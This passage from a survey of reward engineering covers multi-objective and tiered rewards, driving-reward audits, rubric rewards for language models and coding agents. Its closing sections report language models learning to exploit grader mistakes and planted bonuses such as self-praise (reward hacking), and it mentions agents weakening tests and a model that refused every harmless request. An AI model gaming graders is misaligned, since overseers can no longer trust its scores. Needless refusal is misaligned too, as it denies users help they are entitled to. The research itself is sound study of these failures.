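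Vamplew and colleagues propose that future AI systems learn policies for many possible trade-offs between objectives. An overseer selects one policy, and people review the results and adjust the choice. If priorities change, they can switch to another policy without retraining the system. The system might also recognise a trade-off it hasn't met before. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If there is time, the system can ask a person what to do or shut down.

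Someone still has to choose between the policies, which gets harder as the number of components grows. The policies can also be hard to learn. Ding tested a version of Q-learning with vector rewards on Space Traders, a small problem with only nine fixed policies and some randomness in the results of actions. The algorithm did not reliably find the policy with the best average outcome. Redesigning the rewards helped on the original problem but not on a variation of it, and giving the agent statistics from earlier runs helped but did not make it fully reliable. Committing to a whole sequence of actions in advance was guaranteed to work in principle, but it doesn't scale to larger problems.

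Researchers also use separate scores when the objectives come from human judgements. *LEMUR* (2026) learns a reward model for each objective from people's preferences, then uses these models to train a set of policies. According to *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), training a language model on a single combined reward tends to favour whichever objectives are easiest to optimise.

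### Tiered Reward

Zhou and colleagues use Pareto-optimality but keep a single reward. Their Tiered Reward sorts states into ranked tiers and spaces the tiers' rewards far enough apart. Their rule for lava, ordinary ground and goal is the three-tier case.

In their definition, one policy dominates another if, by every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and it is strictly better on one of these counts at some point. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it. The three-tier rule always leads to such a policy. It sets the goal's reward above the total for wandering forever, so reaching the goal later lowers the return. It sets the obstacle's reward below that total, so hitting an obstacle later raises the return. A policy that dominated the highest-return policy would reach the goal sooner or hit obstacles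 later, and so would have an even higher return, which is impossible.

This doesn't settle how much risk the agent should take. Suppose one route reaches the goal 90 per cent of the time and ends in lava 10 per cent of the time, while a cautious route reaches the goal 60 per cent of the time and never touches lava. Neither dominates the other. Take a reward of 1 for the goal and 0 for ordinary ground, and ignore delays:

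| Reward for lava | Risky route | Cautious route | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | risky |
| −100 | −9.1 | 0.6 | cautious |

Both rewards obey the rule, so the designer still chooses a trade-off when picking the numbers, perhaps without realising it. Zhou and colleagues deliberately treat policies that can't be compared under their definition as equally acceptable.

For more than three tiers, numbered from worst to best, the spacing rule is

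r₁ < r₂ / (1 − γ) < r₃ / (1 − γ)² < … ≤ 0

Zhou and colleagues argue that higher tiers then act like goals and lower ones like obstacles, so the agent moves up as fast as it can and tries not to fall back. They prove that no other policy spends less time in the worst tier and at least as much in each of the others. This guarantee is weak because it would hold for any reward that gives the worst tier the lowest number, however the numbers are spaced.

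Agents also learned faster with Tiered Reward than with two alternatives on a grid where they had to collect four flags in order before reaching the goal, with 30 runs per method. The first alternative was a penalty of 1 for every step. The second added potential-based progress rewards to that penalty, with the tiers as the potential, and agents learned orders of magnitude more slowly with it than with the penalty alone. This was partly because the shaped reward gave agents less reason to explore when their estimates of future reward started at zero. Agents still learned faster with Tiered Reward when the estimates started very high, and in three grid worlds where they learned from images.

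More tiers generally helped. In tests on four small worlds, with 300 runs each, agents reached the goal sooner as the number of tiers increased. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the extra information about the environment, which also gives Tiered Reward an advantage over the plain step penalty. But the rewards grow very quickly when the discount factor is close to 1:

| Tier | Reward, γ = 0.5 | Reward, γ = 0.99 |
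|---|---|---|
| 5 (goal) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −5 | −5 |
| 3 | −15 | −505 |
| 2 | −35 | −50,505 |
| 1 (worst) | −75 | −5,050,505 |

Neural networks learn better from small numbers, so Zhou and colleagues rescaled the rewards to lie between −1 and 0. At γ = 0.99, this rescaling makes the top tiers almost indistinguishable. The researchers lowered γ to 0.5 for the image-based tests, but learning still got worse with more than five tiers in one of the three worlds.

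### Is one number enough?

The choice between one reward and several became part of a larger argument about intelligence when Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed, in *Reward is enough*, that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. To keep a kitchen as clean as possible, for example, a robot would need perception, memory and even the social skill to persuade children to make less mess. They think the choice of reward may hardly matter, because even an agent rewarded for each round pebble it collected might invent technologies or found a company to get more of them. Their main evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that developed a wide range of skills at Go from a reward that depended only on whether it won or lost.

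Silver and colleagues say that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. They regard multi-objective learning as a special case whose solutions usually don't generalise. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, since it is a vector with one entry and methods for vectors also cover it. They add that an agent that learns about each component separately can adapt when its priorities change.

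Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, whose importance depends on the situation. They concede that evolution optimises a single objective, reproduction, and that an agent with a single reward might develop several internal objectives in the same way. But they think it is more practical for designers to build the objectives in.

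Vamplew and colleagues' strongest objection is about safety. The pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. Silver and colleagues present the pebble collector as a path to general intelligence and don't discuss what it might do to people who got in its way. Vamplew and colleagues argue that separate objectives would make such a system easier to inspect and correct, though they admit that a superhuman system might still deceive its overseers.

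Both papers could be right about the pebble collector, since it could be highly intelligent and highly dangerous. Silver and colleagues ask what abilities a reward can produce. For reward engineering, the more relevant question is whether a designer can express what they want, and later work has made that question more precise.

Bowling and colleagues accept that vector rewards can express more goals than a single reward can, but point out that the extra goals violate at least one of their conditions for the reward hypothesis. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas* weakens the argument from biology. An animal's many drives don't refute the hypothesis, because a fixed formula can combine them and the state can record that the animal is hungry. A goal such as gathering food while keeping average risk below a limit is a stronger objection, because it violates the independence condition.

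Whether designers need several rewards therefore depends partly on whether they have goals of that kind. Roy and colleagues raise the more practical problem that even if every task had a suitable single reward, it might be far too complicated for a person to write.

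## What is structure supposed to buy for safety, and does it?

Researchers give five safety reasons for writing a reward in parts. Vamplew and colleagues argue that people can inspect and correct separate objectives more easily than a single score. Littman and colleagues want designers to state a task once and reuse it in new environments. Roy and colleagues want designers to state limits directly, apart from the main reward, so that nobody has to guess a penalty. Researchers who study how to explain agents' choices say that separate components show why an agent made a bad decision. Gilbert and colleagues propose that developers record a system's design choices in "Reward Reports", which are easier to write when the reward has named parts.

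These claims are largely about people, but most of the experiments test algorithms. In a few studies, researchers observed people designing rewards, but none of these compared a structured reward with an unstructured one.

### Can people spot a fault by reading the parts?

In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) says a designed reward should be interpretable, leave the best policy unchanged and help the agent learn quickly. One method in the thesis favours rewards that are zero in most states. These rewards are shorter, but the safety claim is that people will notice mistakes in them. A direct test would give people faulty rewards, some mostly zero and some not, and count the faults they find in each kind.

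The closest thing to such a test is *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, in which Brad Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications. The rewards were typically sums of readable terms such as progress, speed and collisions. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. The publications described nine rewards in enough detail to score both cases, and seven of those rewards scored the crash higher.

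Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, shows how reward terms that look right separately can add up to a bad objective. His example gives a reward of 1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. A trip with four steps of progress and a crash earns 3, while staying parked earns 0, so the total reward favors the trip with the crash. Someone who checked the two terms separately would probably approve both, since progress is good and crashes are bad.

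Comparing trips is one of eight sanity checks in the review. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing one of the others is a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Driving rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of for results | 13 of 19 publications clearly used shaping, such as a reward for keeping to the centre of the lane |
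| Order of preference | A worse trip with a higher score | 7 of 9 ranked the crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Too many crashes for each successful trip | All 9 were very lenient |
| Loopholes | Bad habits that the reward encourages | No blatant ones |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes with no effect on the score | Example: passenger comfort |
| Redundant attributes | One outcome counted twice | Example: a collision penalty and a repair bill both count damage to the car |
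| Trial and error | A reward tuned until the agent behaves well | All 8 whose designers described the process |
| Incomplete description | Missing details, such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 |

Separate terms make some of these checks easy, because a reader can see from the list that the reward omits passenger comfort or counts damage twice. But Knox calls comparing whole trips the most powerful method he knows of, and it works equally well on a reward without separate terms, as long as someone can compute each trip's total.

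Designers can sometimes test a component alone. Knox and colleagues considered measuring progress as the share of the route completed. By this measure, a car that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and never starts the others. The researchers would much rather use a car service that cancels half the time than one that always leaves them halfway, so this component is wrong whatever its weight.

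Experts also make mistakes that appear only in the total. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, to write a reward for the toy world about hunger and thirst. The agent should spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners of a grid. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty. Participants had an hour and could also choose the learning algorithm.

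Of the 30 rewards, 25 were correct when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 were correct when they were in opposite corners. One participant chose −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The order looks sensible, but an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.5 per step without ever eating. Whether it can do better depends on the distance to the food, because it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty on each step:

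| | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of becoming thirsty on the way | 27% | 61% |
| Average reward per step, going back and forth | about 0.67 | about 0.41 |
| Average reward per step, staying at the water | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

These averages are rough and ignore discounting, but they show why the same four numbers work in one layout and fail in the other. Booth and colleagues found that 83 per cent of participants set the numbers by judging how good each situation was, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards accumulate. Writing a reward in parts may encourage this mistake, because it leads the designer to judge each part separately.

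### Testing the total against examples

Two small studies suggest that designers do better when a tool checks the whole reward for them. An expert looks at pairs of runs and says which is better. The tool then calculates how far the reward's ranking of the same pairs agrees with the expert's. If there are no ties, the score is

(agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs

so a reward that agrees on 12 pairs out of 15 scores 0.6. This score was the aid that the 11 practitioners tested in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. It raised their success rate at picking rewards that trained good agents by 41 per cent, and 82 per cent of them preferred having it.

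Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave practitioners the harder task of setting all eight weights in the reward for a simulated moon lander. There were again 11 participants. All of them saw 15 pairs of video clips, the expert's preferences and the total reward that their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the agreement score. Agents trained on the final rewards from the group with the score landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the group without it. Participants with the score also reported a 30 per cent lower workload, although they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it.

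The groups were tiny. The 20 per cent average has a standard error of 20 points, which is what you'd get if one of the five participants had written a nearly perfect reward and the other four had failed completely. Both groups had the same eight components, so although the study supports checking the total against examples, it doesn't show that dividing the reward helped.

### Do parts carry over to new environments?

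The claim about reuse has the best experimental support, though the experiment divided the work by environment rather than by component. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and an algorithm merges them.

Suppose a household robot can drive over a rug or go round it. In one house the detour is 3 metres and the robot should take it, so the penalty for crossing the rug must be worth more than 3 metres of driving. In another house the detour is 10 metres and the robot should cross the rug, so the penalty must be below 10. A designer who considers each house separately might write 50 for the first and 1 for the second. Each number produces the right behaviour in its own house but the wrong behaviour in the other. Both behaviours are right only if the true penalty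 is between 3 and 10.

The algorithm applies this reasoning to probabilities. It treats each written reward as evidence about the true reward θ, an idea it takes from the inverse reward design of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues:

P(θ | written rewards) ∝ P(θ) × Π P(written reward i | θ, environment i)

A written reward is evidence for θ, a possible true reward, if it produces behaviour that scores well under θ in the environment it was written for. The robot then plans with the average of the rewards this makes probable.

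Ratner and colleagues compared writing separate rewards with the usual method, in which the designer looks for one reward that works in every training environment. They recruited participants online, 30 for a grid world with five types of terrain and 60 for a simulated robot arm. For the arm, participants used sliders to weight its distance from four things: a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. Everyone used both methods. Over the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4 per cent less time on average, and participants rated it 84.6 per cent higher for ease of use. It also led to 69.8 per cent less regret, the true reward the robot loses in new environments by planning with the designer's reward instead of the true one.

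Part of the benefit could have come from the algorithm instead of from dividing the work. To check, the researchers applied the same inference to the single rewards. This reduced the single rewards' regret in the grid world, but separate rewards still did better in both studies.

Three follow-up experiments in the grid world, with 80 people each, show where the advantage shrinks:

| What varied | Result for separate rewards |
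|---|---|
| Types of terrain in each environment | Better with 3 or 4 of the 5 types, about the same with 2 or all 5 |
| Number of environments | Easier and less regret overall, but a clear saving of time only with 5, not with 3, 7 or 9 |
| How many rewards work in each environment | Faster overall, but no significant gain in regret when few rewards worked |

Dividing the work therefore helps when each environment involves only some of the questions. If every house contains every kind of hazard, the designer has to solve the whole problem for each house.

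The study also made the job easier than it usually is. Participants saw the path the robot should take, so they didn't have to decide what they wanted. The true reward was a weighted sum of the same features they could adjust, so they couldn't be missing a feature they needed.

A reward that works well with one learning algorithm can also work poorly with another. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. Fifteen of them (68 per cent) had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with one algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. This test for overfitting is rather strict, since a participant fails it even if their final choice does better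 with the other two algorithms.

A larger experiment without participants supports the same conclusion. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards for the same toy world and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did during training. The ranking at a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking at 0.8 (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Part of the difference comes from how fast the agents learned rather than from which behaviour was best. Even so, a designer who copies a component and its weight from a successful project has little reason to expect the same result after changing the other settings.

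One response is to look for environments that expose a bad reward before anyone relies on it. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) does this for simulated driving. One of the most useful test cases was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. A simple measure of difficulty would have rated the scene as easy, but the reward led the car to crash. The method beat choosing environments at random or by difficulty, but the designers in the experiment were simulated too.

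### Limits and penalties

A penalty also implies a level of acceptable risk, which the designer may never have worked out. Suppose a successful trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. The order is right. But a car that crashes on one trip in ten averages

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

so it does better by driving than by staying parked. The break-even point is one crash in six trips. If the designer wanted the car to stay parked whenever the risk was above one in a million, the crash would have to score about −10 million.

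Knox and colleagues made this calculation for the nine driving rewards, converting each break-even point into kilometres per collision. None of them required the car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would still have scored better by driving than by staying parked. (One of the nine came from a racing game, so road standards don't apply to it.)

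One argument for mild penalties is that, under harsh ones, an agent that drives badly early in training may correctly learn that it should never move, and then it can't improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty to its true value as the agent's driving improves.

With an explicit limit, a designer states the acceptable crash rate directly, and Roy and colleagues' experiments showed that agents can learn to obey several limits at once. But people might not choose limits more sensibly than penalties, because someone who has never thought about crash rates could pick a bad number for either.

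Knox and colleagues also consider expressing every component in money, so that the weights come from outside the project. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which puts the cost of a one-in-a-million risk of death at $11.60. This makes the trade-off explicit and easy to challenge, but enough saved time would still justify any risk.

### Can a decision be traced to a component?

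When a reward is a sum of components, the agent can learn a separate value for each one, which is a prediction of how much of that component it will collect after an action. The agent picks the action with the highest total value. An observer can then look at the separate values to see how the agent traded one component against another.

The robot with the cup is a good example. With a discount factor of 0.8, a breakage penalty of 3 and a time penalty of 0.2 per step, it took the short route and broke the vase:

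| Component | Short route | Long route | Advantage of short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 8.00 | 5.12 | +2.88 |
| Time | −0.36 | −0.59 | +0.23 |
| Breakage | −3.00 | 0 | −3.00 |
| Total | 4.64 | 4.53 | +0.11 |

The robot expected to break the vase, and the penalty nearly stopped it. Its owner can tell from the table, but not from the totals alone, that the perception system wasn't at fault. The table also shows that most of the pressure to hurry comes from discounting the delivery rather than from the time penalty.

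It doesn't identify a faulty component, however. The robot would go round the vase if the owner raised the breakage penalty to 3.2, removed the time penalty or raised the discount factor to 0.9. Each component measures what it should, and the mistake is in how they combine. The method also works only when the components are added together. If the score is the lowest of several components, as in SPECTRL, the separate values no longer add up to the total.

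Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, use a language model to produce such explanations for agents that engineers have already trained. An operator asks a question in ordinary language, such as why the agent took a certain action. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, reads the code of the reward function and rewrites it to return a separate score for each component. A simulator then runs forward from the action in question, and the system splits the expected return by component and by time:

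value of an action = average of Σ (over components k) Σ (over steps t) γ^t × r(t, k)

The operator can therefore see which objective benefits and when. The test case was four connected water tanks, with two pumps that had to keep the lower tanks at the right levels. Pumping water into one tank affected the others, so the objectives competed.

The system matched questions to the right kind of explanation 96.7 per cent of the time, but Kim and colleagues evaluated the explanations only qualitatively. These results support the claim that software can break a decision down, but they don't show that operators who see the breakdown will find a faulty reward sooner. Testing that would require planting faults in a reward and measuring how long people take to find them with and without the explanation.

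### Would a record help an auditor?

The review by Knox and colleagues shows that a written reward can be audited without training an agent. The reviewers calculated how nine rewards scored a crash. But for nine of the ten systems they examined most closely, they first had to ask the designers for missing details, such as the rule for ending a run, so a list of components would not have been enough for the calculation.

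They also suspect that designers who leave out such details tend to write worse rewards, but they didn't test this. Nor did they compare audits of structured and unstructured rewards, so the claim that structure helps auditors is plausible but untested. The argument is that an auditor can more easily question a written crash penalty than one that exists only in a neural network's weights.

### How far do the small tasks carry?

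Grid worlds and moon landers have an agreed measure of success, which makes the experiments possible but also limits what they show. Booth and colleagues could tell that 16 of the 30 rewards were wrong because they knew the true objective, the number of steps without hunger. Their negative result probably carries over to larger tasks, since experts who overlook how four numbers add up are unlikely to do better with forty. The positive results are less certain to carry over, because a method that helps people recover a known reward from five features may not help when they don't know which features matter.

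Checking behaviour by eye also gets harder as the task gets more realistic. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested systems in which language models write rewards, mostly as weighted sums, and revise them after seeing how the trained agents perform. Some also show the model how each reward component changed during training. Two of the researchers watched the trained robots and rated how fully they completed their tasks. Their ratings followed the official scores closely for simple arm movements (a correlation of 0.78), but only weakly for robots assisting patients (0.36) and for humanoids (0.26).

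Two raters are very few, but some of the failures were clear. Nine policies for walking or crawling earned at least 75 per cent of the official reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the official reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons. That is enough to cause severe pain, yet contact force is hard to see in a video. The robot did badly on a separate score for what patients would prefer, which is a point in favour of keeping such scores apart. However, this score exposed the problem because someone had thought to include the patient's preferences.

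## How are the rewards of language models split into parts?

A driving agent's reward can be based on measurable events such as collisions. The quality of advice about a sick child can't be measured that way, so developers who train language models have to base the score on someone's judgement. For several years they mostly gave the whole answer a single score, but many now score it separately on each criterion in a list.

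### From one preference score to rules

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two answers, over many pairs. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices and supplies the reward. But nobody can look up why the reward model scored one answer above another, and it may have learned to reward length or tidy formatting.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes the trouble this caused at OpenAI. Some annotators who ranked replies about self-harm favoured those with a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help users elsewhere. Fixing such a preference often means collecting new comparisons. In another case, a model trained on human safety comparisons refused every harmless request in the evaluation set because the data contained too few low-ranked refusals.

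Their alternative breaks the desired behaviour into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A grader, itself a language model, estimates the probability φ that each proposition is true. The reward is then

total reward = helpfulness score from a reward model + Σ wᵢ × φᵢ

To set the weights w, Mu and colleagues generated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with forbidden content. A program then chose the weights that minimised the average, over pairs of answers, of

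max(0, 1 + reward of worse answer − reward of better answer)

This is zero only when the better answer scores at least 1 higher than the worse one. The designers state which answers are better and the program finds the weights, so they don't have to tune them by trial and error. Each type of reply has only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

Human evaluators compared three versions of a large model:

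| Training data | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is a kind of average that treats both failures as equally bad, so a developer who considers an unsafe answer much worse than a needless refusal might still choose the human comparisons. The rules required far less human labour, since the researchers labelled only 518 answers to tune the grader's instructions. But they also required an accurate grader, and accuracy on the propositions rose from 44 per cent for the smallest model tested to 94 per cent for the largest.

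### Training on a rubric

Rule-based rewards use the same few propositions for every request of a given type. A rubric can be different for every question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, on medical and scientific questions in five steps:

1. A stronger language model reads the question and a reference answer, writes 7 to 20 criteria, and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
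2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A grader, GPT-4o-mini, gives each answer 1 or 0 on each criterion.
4. A program divides the weight of the criteria that the answer meets by the total weight. An essential criterion has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and an avoided pitfall 0.9.
5. The training algorithm makes the better answers in the group more likely and the worse ones less likely.

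In a variant, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10, so nobody has to choose weights.

The algorithm in the last step, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If all four score the same, the model learns nothing from them, so a rubric is only useful if it gives different scores to the model's answers.

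*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that criteria with equal weights can have unequal influence when the grader gives partial scores. If meeting one criterion raises its score from 0.1 to 0.9, and meeting another raises its score only from 0.4 to 0.6, the first adds four times as much to the reward.

Gunjal and colleagues tested their method on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The rubric results here use the variant with a single rating:

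| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating by a grader that sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The rubric adds about 8 points without a reference answer and about 4 with one. GPT-4o-mini also graded the evaluation, so the trained model may have gained partly by learning to produce answers that this grader scores highly. A multiple-choice science test avoids this problem, and on that test the best rubric method beat the plain rating by up to a relative 7 per cent.

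The importance labels didn't help. Models trained without them scored 38.8 per cent, compared with 37.2 per cent for the full rubric, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a language model has trouble writing useful pitfalls because it has to foresee how another model will go wrong.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to everyday requests. To write each checklist, a model looks at answers of varying quality and lists the ways they could fail. A larger model then scores new answers on each item from 0 to 100, averaged over 25 attempts. A small program also scores items that code can check exactly, such as whether a word appears. The weighted average of the item scores determines which of two answers the model being trained should learn to prefer.

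The researchers compared checklists with two reward models and with the same grader working without a checklist:

| Training signal | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
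| Grader without checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklist improved scores on all five tests. It did best on the first three, which measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, but the Skywork reward model did better on the two tests of general conversation. Checklist scores were also worse at picking the safer of two answers (71.4 per cent correct, against 93.0 for Skywork), so the paper's title overstates the results.

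Rubrics can also supplement a program's check of the final answer. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), adding rubric credit to a reward for correct final answers raised a model's average score on questions about images by 1.79 points, though it didn't help on every benchmark.

### A worked example

Suppose a parent writes that their two-month-old baby has a fever of 38.5 °C and asks what to do. At that age a fever needs urgent medical attention. A rubric might have five criteria:

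| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical care now | 5 | yes | no |
| Lists danger signs, such as trouble breathing | 3 | yes | yes |
| Warns against giving medicine without asking a doctor | 3 | no | yes |
| Explains how to keep the baby comfortable and fed | 2 | no | yes |
| Explains how to take the temperature correctly | 2 | no | yes |
| **Weighted sum** | 15 | 8/15 = 0.53 | 10/15 = 0.67 |
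| **Weighted sum, with medical care required** | 15 | 0.53 | 0 |

Answer A is two sentences telling the family to go to hospital, and answer B is a well-organised page suggesting that they wait until morning. The weighted sum gives B the higher score, so GRPO would train the model to write more answers like B. A would score higher if an answer had to recommend medical care to score at all.

Raising the weight of the first criterion above 7 would also put A ahead, but only until someone added a few more items that B could satisfy. A rubric from Gunjal and colleagues shows how this can happen. It concerns a patient with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives a dose of 780 units of bicarbonate, but a safe first dose is about 150. The rubric gives 5 of its 22 positive points for recommending the safe dose and another 5 for applying the formula.

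Several recent systems make some criteria mandatory. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer scores below half on any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking tasks, gives zero for any failed mandatory requirement. If a program can check a requirement, its result overrides the grader's. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which an answer earns credit for one criterion despite failing another that the first depends on. It records these dependencies in a graph and accounts for them when combining the scores.

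However, a required item can slow learning. If all 16 answers in a group fail to recommend medical care, they all score zero, so the model gets no signal that some were closer than others.

### Tests, style and graders in coding agents

Software gives designers more to work with, because they can run the code. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, reviewed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and classified rewards by source, granularity and aggregation. They identify three kinds of source:

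| Source | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Whether the code compiles and passes tests | Results can be slow, costly or rarely positive |
| Comparison with a reference | Similarity to a known fix | Similar code can still be wrong or insecure |
| Learned judgement | A model's rating of readability or reasoning | The agent can exploit it, and its standards can drift |

Granularity is the amount of work that each score covers, from a single token or line to a whole program or a long series of actions. Masud and colleagues recommend scoring at the finest level at which the feedback is still reliable. If only the finished program can be tested, the score should cover the whole program.

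Aggregation is another word for scalarisation, and here too most designers use a fixed weighted sum. Whether this does harm depends on the components. *MAS-OPD* (2026) gives a coding agent 0.1 for code that builds, 0.1 for code that runs and up to 0.8 for the share of tests passed. Code that fails every test can still earn 0.2, but this matters little, because code has to build before it can pass any tests. If style is a component, however, good style can make up for failed tests. With a weight of 0.6 for tests and 0.4 for style, code that gets full marks for style but passes only 60 per cent of the tests scores 0.76, while code that passes every test but gets no marks for style scores 0.6.

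Masud and colleagues therefore advise designers not to let other scores make up for failed tests. One system they review, Posterior-GRPO, rewards good reasoning only if the code works. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a reward that multiplies the test result by two rubric scores. One rubric scores the code, and the other scores how the agent worked, such as whether it gathered evidence and checked the effects of its changes. A test result of 1 with rubric scores of 0.9 and 0.6 gives a reward of 0.54, while a test result of 0 always gives a reward of 0. When every attempt passes the tests, the rubric scores still separate careful work from careless work, so the agent can keep learning.

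The grader in that system enters the agent's working environment and inspects the code and the results of running it. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), an agent instead studies the existing code and its style, then writes a rubric that another model can apply without running any code. Some rubric items guard against cheating, such as weakening the tests.

Masud and colleagues complain that papers often report how well the finished agent does but give little evidence about the reward itself. They want researchers to report how closely each proxy score tracks the real outcome and what happens when they remove a component of the reward.

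### When the grader is wrong

A rubric makes each judgement visible, but a grader model still makes it, and the model being trained learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They had three leading models check the grades. The weak grader wrongly passed about 10 per cent of medical criteria and 20 per cent of scientific ones before training. The stronger grader wrongly passed about 5 per cent.

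During training, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which an answer had just started to earn credit and calculated how many of these all three checkers rejected:

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

These shares are much higher than the original error rates because training reinforces whatever earns credit, including credit given by mistake. The errors were of three kinds, each about a third of the total. The grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, read something into the answer that wasn't there, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. Both graders made these errors in nearly the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

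*MetaRubric* (2026) reports a similar fault in training language models on medical tasks, where graders gave answers high scores on criteria even when the answers lacked the required information. Explicit checks for that information, together with rubrics that adapt during training, gave better results than fixed rubrics.

Using several graders doesn't necessarily help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three graders was less accurate than the best single grader on every set of questions. Mahmoud and colleagues' checkers can also be wrong, though they agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

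Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately gave a grader known faults. The grader added a bonus of 0.5 for a feature with no value to the user, such as self-praise. In six of eight experiments the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478 of training. Exploitation generally began sooner when good answers already tended to contain the feature, because ordinary training then made the feature more common. On HealthBench, a model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for one trained without it and 42.8 before training.

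### Higher scores, worse answers

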